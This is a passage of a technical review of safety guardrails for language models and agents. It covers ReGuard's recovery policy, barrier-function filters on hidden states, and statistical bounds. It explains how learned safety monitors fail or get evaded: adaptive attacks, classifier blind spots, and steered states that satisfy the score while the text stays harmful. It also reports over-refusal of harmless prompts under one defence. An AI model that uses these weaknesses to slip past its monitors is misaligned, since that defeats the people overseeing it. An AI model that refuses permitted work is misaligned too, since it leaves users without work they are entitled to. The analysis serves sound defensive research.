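An agent that stops steering a moving car may crash it, whereas a chatbot can end a conversation without causing an accident. Pandya and Bland (proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, 2026) therefore built ReGuard, short for "recovery guardrail", which replaces a risky action instead of refusing to act.

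They define failure by what happens in the world, not by what the agent writes. A margin ℓ(s) measures how far the world state s is from failure, for instance the distance from the car to the nearest obstacle or road edge. The agent receives only a text description of the world, which the guardrail's network encodes as z. For each possible action a, the guardrail learns a safety value:

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s') + γ min { ℓ(s'), max over a' of Q(z', a') }

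Here s' and z' are the world state and its encoding after the action. Unlike BRT-Align's recursion, the formula takes a maximum over actions. With γ close to 1, Q is roughly the smallest margin that will follow if the agent takes action a now and the guardrail chooses the best actions from then on. If Q is positive, the guardrail allows the action. Otherwise it replaces the action with the one that has the highest Q.

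A shopping task from the paper shows why the guardrail has to look ahead. A cart holds seven items worth $469.89, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove five items before checkout. The table lists the choices Llama-3.1-8B made without a guardrail. The last column gives the lowest total the agent could still reach by checkout.

| Item removed | Cart total | Removals left | Lowest reachable total |
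|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | $469.89 | 5 | $31.46 |
| $68.50 | $401.39 | 4 | $31.46 |
| $23.95 | $377.44 | 3 | $31.46 |
| $14.47 | $362.97 | 2 | $50.99 |
| $34.00 | $328.97 | 1 | $118.98 |
| $209.99 | $118.98 | 0 | $118.98 |

The third removal makes failure unavoidable, by 99 cents, but a check on the cart's current value would show steady progress because every removal lowers the total. In reachability terms, the cart has entered the backward reachable tube with two moves left. An exact Q would be negative for that removal, and the guardrail would choose a different item. With ReGuard, the agent finished at $40.94.

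### Learning the value by trial

Pandya and Bland learn Q through reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by acting and observing the results. A small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, acts in a simulator. After each action, the training procedure uses the simulator's margin to move the model's estimate of Q closer to the right-hand side of the formula.

The model's raw score for each token serves as the Q-value of choosing that token. A model that optimises only for safety may start to write gibberish, so training is limited to tokens that have a fairly high probability under the original model. The driving version also includes a target to reach, because otherwise a car that avoided every obstacle without going anywhere would count as a success. Pandya and Bland report training times of 66 to 150 hours on a single GPU, depending on the task. They claim no formal guarantee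 for the result.

### Driving and shopping

In the driving simulation, a car moves at constant speed past two obstacles and can only steer left, steer right or go straight. The researchers first let each system drive by itself:

| Driver | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller that knows the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
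| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard comes fairly close to the controller with perfect information, although its only input is text. The GPT models had no training for this task and little or no time to reason, so their results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

ReGuard overestimates its ability to recover. It approved 99% of the actions from which its recovery succeeded, but also 44% of those from which its recovery failed.

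The researchers then used ReGuard to supervise three other language models as they drove. All three succeeded more often with ReGuard than with a version of LlamaGuard that was trained for the same task but can only stop the car. Stopping led to the fewest failures because it ended the simulation before the crash, but cars reached the goal no more often than without a guardrail. Adding a recovery policy to LlamaGuard barely helped, because its monitor had learned to recognise only actions that cause a failure at the next step, and by then it was often too late to steer away.

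In a third test, ReGuard could only give advice to a simulated driver, played by Llama-3.1-8B. Failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. When the driver ignored any advice that didn't sound urgent, failures fell only from 67.8% to 57.1%. The researchers supplied the correct steering choice, so this experiment measures only how well ReGuard persuades the driver to follow it.

The shopping experiment provides weak evidence. ReGuard met the budget for seven of eight starting carts, but so did GPT-4o without special training. The three Llama models met it for four or five. The paper mentions bankruptcy when it introduces the problem, but the experiment tests only whether a cart stays under $50.

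### Failures that can be checked and failures that must be judged

A simulator can determine whether a car has hit an obstacle or a cart exceeds its budget, but deciding whether a conversation is harmful takes judgement. Hu and colleagues use GPT-4o to make that judgement in both training and testing, so their results have the same weakness as those of *BarrierSteer*. The cutoff is also a choice. Counting a rating of 4 as unsafe would change the safe set and the success rates for the same conversations. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) trains a moderator on human-annotated conversations to warn the model of hidden malicious intent, and reports a 51.2% reduction in attack success. Human labels remove the dependence on one language model, but people still have to decide what counts as harm.

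The driving experiments suggest how much a reliable signal helps. Pandya and Bland trained two more drivers by rewarding individual actions. One was rewarded for matching the controller that knows the true state, and it reached the goal 81.9% of the time. The other was rewarded based on a language model's judgment of whether each action would keep the car safe, and it succeeded 44.4% of the time. Language models were poor judges of this task, so the gap may be smaller where they judge better. In conversations, however, no controller has perfect information, so the gap can't be measured this way.

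The simulator also lets the researchers check what follows each action beyond the next step, so the guardrail can learn which situations are still recoverable. A dialogue filter would need a simulated user to learn this, and its results would depend on how realistically that user behaved.

ReGuard is less general than the method of Hu and colleagues, who trained one filter and applied it to conversations on many subjects. ReGuard can supervise different language models without retraining, but each new task needs its own simulator, a margin function and days of training. Pandya and Bland name the need for reliable simulators and the fixed safety rule as their main limitations. Many harms that an agent could cause, such as a breach of privacy or a misleading email, also have no margin that a program can easily compute.

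A rule that a program can check may also leave out much of what the user wants. The shopping rule limits only the total price, so an agent that deleted the one item the user needed would still satisfy it as long as the rest cost less than $50.

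## What a certificate over hidden states says about harm

Filters on hidden states use a learned score for harm, because a program can't check a vector of 4,096 numbers for harm in the way it can check a $50 limit by adding up prices. The filters' theorems are therefore about that score. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that BarrierSteer's guarantees hold only if the learned barriers capture the intended safety property, and that they apply to hidden states, with no strict guarantee for the text. There is a semantic gap between lying outside a learned safe set and being harmful. Treating the two as equivalent requires several separate assumptions, some of which are much easier to test than others.

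### From a vector to an effect

Four statements about an answer lead from the certificate to harm:

1. The hidden states stayed in the learned safe set.
2. A particular judge rates the text harmless.
3. The text is harmless in its context, given who asks and why.
4. Nobody comes to harm because of it.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. The classifier may misclassify a state, so the text fails its rating even though b never became negative. A judge that checks for insults will pass a polite recipe for poison. A reader who confuses milligrams with grams can be injured by following a correct answer about a medicine.

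A classifier can also make the opposite error and flag harmless text. In one example from Karnik and Bansal, a user asks about the proper use of a vulgar insult, and gpt-oss-20b explains the grammar of two vulgar nouns. Their classifier rates the explanation as offensive, though it seems unlikely to hurt anyone.

The methods in this field differ in how far along this chain they reach:

| Method | What its proof or training covers | Where that ends |
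|---|---|---|
| SaP | No proof about generation; training separates labelled states | Hidden states |
| BarrierSteer | The barrier condition for one idealised correction | Hidden states |
| LiSeCo | A probe's score at each controlled layer | Hidden states |
| A-LQR | Distance from the average path of wanted examples | Hidden states |
| First-token control | A toxicity score in an idealised transformer | A rating, within the idealised model |
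| CBF-LLM | A classifier's score for the actual text | A rating of the text |
| Dialogue filter | Ratings of replies, if the predictor is correct | A rating of the text |
| BRT-Align | No proof; a forecast of a classifier's rating | A rating of the text |
| ReGuard | No proof; a value learned from a simulator | Effects, in the simulator |

No proof in the table establishes anything beyond a rating. CBF-LLM reaches a rating most directly because it scores the text itself, which avoids the step from vectors to words. ReGuard is the only method whose training target is an effect.

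### World model, specification and verifier

Chen and colleagues connect SaP to guaranteed safe AI, a research programme for AI systems with quantifiable safety assurances. Under this approach, an assurance needs three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

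All three are easy to identify in the example of the robot and the wall. The equation of motion is the world model, and the barrier theorem provides the verification. The specification is b(x) = 10 − x, which reaches zero when the robot touches the wall.

A filter on hidden states also has a world model, a specification and a verifier. Its world model covers only the network, because its equations describe how one vector turns into the next. Its specification classifies vectors rather than their effects, so nothing has yet happened in the world when b reaches zero. The verifier is stronger, since software can evaluate b at every token and the theorems, where they hold, cover what happens between tokens. The filter still lacks a description of what people do with a text and of which results are acceptable, and a stronger barrier theorem would not provide either.

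In deriving SaP, Chen and colleagues interpret each label as showing whether expected future costs stay within their budget. If those costs measured harm to people, the labels would carry information about effects, but the labels come from annotators who rated a finished text or from a record of whether an attack succeeded.

### What perfect invariance would leave

Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts would lead to harmful answers without a filter, and the learned safe set excludes the hidden states of 95 of those answers. A controller that achieves perfect forward invariance prevents those 95. The model still gives the other five because b stays positive throughout them and the controller doesn't intervene.

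The table shows what a developer gains by improving the controller and what they gain by improving the set:

| Harmful answers the set excludes | Corrections that work | Harmful answers left |
|---|---|---|
| 95 of 100 | 90% | 14.5 |
| 95 of 100 | 99% | 5.95 |
| 95 of 100 | 100% | 5 |
| 99 of 100 | 99% | 1.99 |

Once corrections work 99% of the time, making them perfect would prevent about one more harmful answer in 10,000. A set that flagged four more of the harmful answers in 10,000 would prevent about four. Theorems about invariance improve the controller, so at this point they don't address most of the remaining risk.

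Five is also optimistic. It assumes that every corrected answer is harmless, but invariance only ensures that the corrected state lies in the set, and some states in the set are known to produce harmful answers. It also assumes that prompts are a random sample, but an attacker can keep trying new ones. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, 14 attempts give a 51% chance that at least one works, and the attacker can then reuse the successful prompt.

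False alarms add up over tokens in the same way. If the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of tokens in harmless text, and these errors are independent, the share of harmless 500-token answers it touches is

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

The filter would touch about 3,900 of the 9,900 harmless answers in the example. Only about 2.4% of all the answers it touched would have been harmful. To touch no more than 1% of harmless answers, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.002% per token.

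Real errors tend to cluster, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. If the same 0.1% of tokens were flagged in runs of ten, the filter would intervene in only about 5% of harmless answers. A correction may also be too small to change a word. Developers therefore can't infer the number of altered answers from per-token accuracy and have to count them directly.

### Almost any score can be a barrier

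The theorem of Silvestre and colleagues assumes little about the toxicity score beyond smoothness. They call this the strength of the result and conclude that controlling the first token is enough to prevent toxic output. Even if the theorem had no gaps, that conclusion would depend entirely on how well the score measures toxicity. A smooth measure of how French a text sounds could meet the same assumptions, and the theorem would then apply to preventing French-sounding output.

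Under BarrierSteer's dynamics, almost any smooth classifier qualifies as a barrier, including one trained with the labels "safe" and "unsafe" swapped. Swapping the labels turns b into roughly −b, which qualifies whenever b does because its gradient is zero at exactly the same points. For example, if b(h) = 2 − h₁, the swapped barrier is h₁ − 2, and the same proof guarantees that h₁ stays at 2 or above, where the text is unsafe.

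A valid barrier is more informative for a robot because its motors and brakes are limited. The distance to the wall was a valid barrier for the robot that could stop instantly but not for the one with mass, so finding a valid barrier gives some information about what the machine can do. With unlimited control, almost every function is a valid barrier, so validity gives almost no information.

This argument correctly shows that we cannot infer from b being a valid barrier that the safe set contains no harmful text. It does not weaken the experimental results, however. BarrierSteer stopped nearly all static attacks, which a barrier trained on swapped labels would probably not have done. The evidence that b is related to harm comes from those tests and does not depend on the theorem.

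### Steered states are new to the classifier

Researchers train b on hidden states from ordinary text, but the filter changes a hidden state until b classifies it as safe. The resulting states may be exactly the ones that b misclassifies.

A filter can satisfy its classifier without making the text less harmful. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, and the text is harmful whenever the first is above 2. The second entry records something that usually accompanies harm, such as an aggressive tone, so harmful texts in the training data have the state (3, 3) and harmless ones (1, 1). The classifier b = 2 − h₂, which labels a state safe when b ≥ 0, makes no mistakes on this data. The filter makes the smallest change to (3, 3) that gives b ≥ 0, which leads to (3, 2). The text becomes calmer but is just as harmful, because the first entry is still 3.

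The classifier made no errors on its own test data, so its accuracy there would not have revealed the problem. This is another reason accuracy predicted defence so poorly in the experiments with SaP.

Steering can also change things that the score does not measure. Karnik and Bansal give an example in which Falcon-7B continues a sentence about a right-wing commentator. In the original continuation, the commentator is caught in a lie, and right-wing media defend it. With the filter, the continuation ends with the claim that both sides of politics are dishonest. They present this as a reduction in political bias, but their classifier rates offensive language, not political bias, and another user might consider the change a distortion.

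The objection is serious for a certificate but less so for a measured attack success rate, because the judge scores the text the model wrote after steering, so the rate already includes any harm from misleading corrections that the judge can recognise. A developer could also reduce the problem by labelling answers written with the filter on, adding their hidden states to the training data and retraining b. This would take several rounds, since each new b leads to new corrections and therefore new states.

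### A judge supplies the definition of harm

Karnik and Bansal define the failure set in their theory as harmful responses, such as violent instructions, toxicity and self-harm. The tweet classifier in their experiments measures offensiveness, which matches only the toxicity example.

The difference shows up in the share of unsteered answers that this classifier considers unsafe. RealToxicity consists of sentence openings from the web, and UltraSafety of 3,000 prompts written as harmful instructions:

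| Model | Unsafe on RealToxicity | Unsafe on UltraSafety |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 9.35% | 2.10% |
| Llama2-7B | 11.48% | 4.05% |
| Ministral-8B | 10.45% | 1.64% |
| Falcon-7B | 9.07% | 0.83% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.33% | 0.40% |

For all five models, harmful instructions produced fewer "unsafe" answers than ordinary sentence openings. Refusals may explain some of this, particularly for gpt-oss-20b. But Karnik and Bansal cite the base versions of Qwen2, Llama2 and Falcon, which have no chat training, so frequent refusals are unlikely there. Some answers may have been too incoherent to help anyone. A more worrying explanation is that the classifier missed harmful answers, since a model can explain how to commit a crime without using offensive words. Karnik and Bansal say other classifiers would work in their framework. That is an advantage, but the recursion will run equally well with a classifier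 that misses most of the harm.

HarmBench's classifier is better suited to this purpose, because it checks whether a reply carries out the harmful request. But BarrierSteer used it for both training and evaluation, so the results can miss the classifier's own errors. Suppose 1,000 replies to attacks include 200 that people would consider harmful, and the classifier flags 160 of them. A filter that perfectly reproduces the classifier's labels removes those 160. Measured attack success falls from 16% to zero, while the true share of harmful replies falls from 20% to 4%. The true share may fall by less, because some corrected replies may still be harmful in ways the classifier misses.

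People labelled the BeaverTails data, so the labels are closer to human judgement. Chen and colleagues argue that natural language intrinsically reflects the constraints on safe and ethical speech, which is a reason to expect labelled texts to contain much of what a filter needs to learn. But a label on a question and its answer records how the text looks to an annotator, not who asked the question or what that person did with the answer.

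Somebody has to define harm, so relying on a judge is not a flaw in itself, but it matters whether the results hold under a different judge. To test this, researchers could train the filter on labels from HarmBench's classifier, have people grade the answers, and publish the cases where the human grades and the classifier's labels differ. This would show whether the filter reduces harm or has only learned patterns specific to the classifier.

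### The same text can be harmless or harmful

A nurse and a person who plans to poison a relative can ask about the same lethal dose in the same words. If the model also samples the same tokens in both conversations, its hidden states are identical. Any function b of those states then has the same values in both, no matter how large the network that computes it or how good the labels, so the filter has to treat both users the same way and will be wrong about one of them.

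The choice between answering and blocking depends on how bad each mistake would be. If one in 1,000 people who send this question has bad intentions, blocking the answer also turns away the other 999, so it makes sense only if the expected harm from answering the one is more than 999 times as bad as a needless refusal. A learned safe set contains such a decision for every ambiguous question, although nobody has written down the relative harms. The judge's labels and the weight that training gives to unsafe examples determine them implicitly.

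Harm can also come from a combination of answers. A user might divide a dangerous task into ordinary chemistry questions, send them from separate accounts and combine the answers. A filter that checks answers one at a time can't prevent this without refusing some answers that are harmless by themselves. A filter that keeps a state for the whole conversation can detect a pattern within that conversation, but not one that spans several accounts or depends on what the user already knows from a textbook.

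These limits apply equally to a human moderator who sees only the text. They matter less for text that is harmful in almost any conversation, such as a direct threat or a complete set of instructions for a bomb. For such text, a certificate about hidden states could in principle come close to a certificate about harm. It can't do so for questions about medicine, chemistry or computer security, where the asker's purpose matters most and production probes already perform poorly.

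### Conditional guarantees, margins and layers

A theorem with assumptions can still be useful, just as a bridge certificate for 40-tonne lorries is useful even though the bridge may collapse under a heavier one. Every engineering guarantee is conditional. But the assumption that b captures harm is harder to check than the weight of a lorry, because nobody can measure it directly. Attackers also search for prompts that b misclassifies, whereas ordinary bridge traffic isn't adversarial.

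A conditional guarantee should also be stated with its conditions. Singh and colleagues list what their model leaves out, including separate layers, finite numerical precision and token sampling. Silvestre and colleagues are less careful when they say their modification is sufficient to ensure that the output "never becomes toxic". Readers who know only that sentence would expect a much stronger guarantee than the proof supports.

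A second reply is that a safety margin can compensate for errors in the score, as it does when a smooth approximation replaces the original classifier and the two scores always stay close. A margin works well against many small errors.

A safety margin on the toxicity limit can't compensate for large scoring errors, because the margin has to be smaller than the limit itself. The simulation by Singh and colleagues uses a limit of 0.5. If the classifier gives a polite poison recipe a score of 0.02 where a careful reader would give 0.9, the error is 0.88, which is larger than any permitted margin. Researchers can at least estimate the largest error in going from one classifier to another, but in going from a classifier to actual harm, a single misjudgement this large makes the required margin impossible.

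The third reply is that developers can combine several filters. If two filters each miss 5% of harmful answers and their errors are independent, together they would miss 0.25%. But filters trained using the same judge are unlikely to have independent errors. If one filter misses five harmful answers in a hundred and the other misses four of those same five, the pair still misses 4%. Combining safeguards helps most when they depend on different information, as when one reads hidden states, another reads the finished text and a third limits what an agent can do.

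The results of Tran and colleagues suggest that adding a second defence could stop more attacks but also make the model less useful. On Qwen2-1.5B, the adaptive attack succeeded 24.8% of the time against BarrierSteer and 40% against Self-Reminder, a defence that adds safety reminders to the prompt. Tran and colleagues did not test the two together, but an attack would get past both about 10% of the time if the defences failed independently, and 24.8% of the time if the same attacks defeated both. On Llama2-7B, the attack succeeded only 2% of the time against Self-Reminder alone, but the model refused 68% of harmless prompts, compared with 41.6% without a defence, and its accuracy on mathematical problems fell from 20.9% to 9.6%.

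### Statistical bounds

If nobody can prove that b captures harm, developers can still estimate how often it fails. The simplest bound uses a test without failures. When a filter passes n independent trials with no harmful answer, the true failure rate p satisfies, with 95% confidence,

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

BarrierSteer's perfect static result on Gemma-2-9B came from 80 behaviours and nine attack methods. Attacks on the same behaviour are related, so it is safer to count 80 trials than 720. The bound is then 3.7%, compared with 0.4% for 720 independent trials. Both bounds hold only if the behaviours are a random sample of those that will reach the filter and HarmBench's classifier judges the replies correctly.

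Results for the same model show how much depends on the first assumption. A bound of 3.7% for prompts from a fixed source is compatible with the adaptive attack's 53% success rate, because a statistical bound is valid only for new prompts that arise in the same way as the test prompts. An attacker has a strong incentive to use prompts that arise differently.

Conformal prediction uses a similar idea to choose a threshold. Take n harmful answers that the classifier has not seen, and give each answer the lowest value of b among its tokens. Let τ be the k-th highest of these n values, and pass a new answer only if its own lowest value is above τ. If the new answer comes from the same source and is harmful, then

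P(the filter passes it) ≤ k / (n + 1)

With 99 examples and k = 5, the filter passes at most 5% of harmful answers on average. A limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 examples and a threshold set at the highest value among them. The method works with any classifier, but a poor one leads to a threshold that also blocks most harmless answers.

Conformal thresholds suit a monitor better than a steering filter. A steering filter moves hidden states until they pass the threshold, so the new states no longer come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, and the bound doesn't apply to them. A developer can avoid this problem by running the whole steered system on fresh prompts and applying the simpler bound to the finished answers.

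An overall average can also hide a weakness against one kind of harm, as it did for the simulated ball in the maze. Calibrating separately for each kind would prevent this but require more harmful examples. With the 14 categories of BeaverTails, a limit of 5% per category would require about 1,400 harmful examples, and a limit of 0.1% about 14,000.

Bounds on learning are less practical. Chen and colleagues say that the existing results for polytopes depend on strong assumptions that are hard to verify in practice. Under their bound, reducing the permitted error tenfold also requires more than 100 times as many examples.

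### Uncertainty estimates and verified barriers

Some robot filters treat disagreement between several predictors as a sign of danger, and a similar filter could be built for language models. A developer would train several versions of b and count a state as unsafe if their scores differ too much. This addresses unfamiliar steered states, because networks trained on the same data often disagree far from it. In the example with the states (3, 3) and (1, 1), one network might rely on the first entry and another on the second. They would agree on all the training data but disagree about the corrected state (3, 2), so the filter would reject that state and search for another correction.

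However, measuring disagreement among networks does not correct the judge's errors. Five networks trained on ratings of offensive tweets will probably all approve of the polite recipe. Caution also reduces performance, since the uncertainty-aware robot filter overrode far more actions than the earlier version.

A verified barrier is one for which someone has proved the barrier condition at every state in a region, not only at sampled states. For a neural network b, this means calculating limits on its output over whole boxes of hidden states. The number of dimensions makes this difficult even for a linear probe. If every entry of the hidden state may vary by up to δ, the score can change by as much as

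δ (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_n|)

If each of a hidden state's 4,096 entries can change by δ = 0.01 and the weights of a linear barrier have an average size of 0.05, the barrier's score can change by about 2. A box that is tiny in every direction can therefore contain both clearly safe and clearly unsafe states, and the verifier has to divide it into smaller boxes. Curved barriers add approximation errors at each layer of the network.

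A filter may not need a verified region, because it can evaluate b again after each correction to check that particular state. Verifying the region in advance would also ensure that a suitable correction exists at the next token. Neither check measures harm, since a barrier trained on swapped labels would still pass verification as long as the conditions on its gradient and motion held.

### Specifications tied to outcomes

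The remaining remedy is to change what the specification describes. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that people can analyse formally and use for prediction. As an agent interacts with its environment, it would improve its predictions and build a symbolic abstraction, which is a simplified description with a manageable number of distinct situations. A verifier could then check a plan against that description, and measured deviations would show where the world model needs correction.

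The paper presents this as a vision, but it cites several results as evidence that the parts are feasible, including work on world models whose abstraction error researchers can measure. They can then account for that error in the guarantee. If the simplified model puts the risk of failure at 1%, and its estimate is off by at most two percentage points, the real risk is at most 3%. Filters on hidden states have no comparable figure for how closely b tracks harm.

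Outcome-based specifications are most promising where a language model acts through software. For an assistant that sends email, a company could specify that no customer record may leave its network. A program can check each message and attachment before it is sent, whatever the model's hidden states were when it wrote the message. A filter on hidden states could still help by warning early, before the assistant spends an hour on a plan that the final check will block. But the specification covers only the harms the company thought of, so it would not stop a fraudulent message that contains no customer records.

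Advice to a person is harder for a certificate to cover. The world model would have to predict what readers do with an answer, including readers who lie about their purpose. An error bound for those predictions would require data on what people did after reading, which chat logs usually don't contain.
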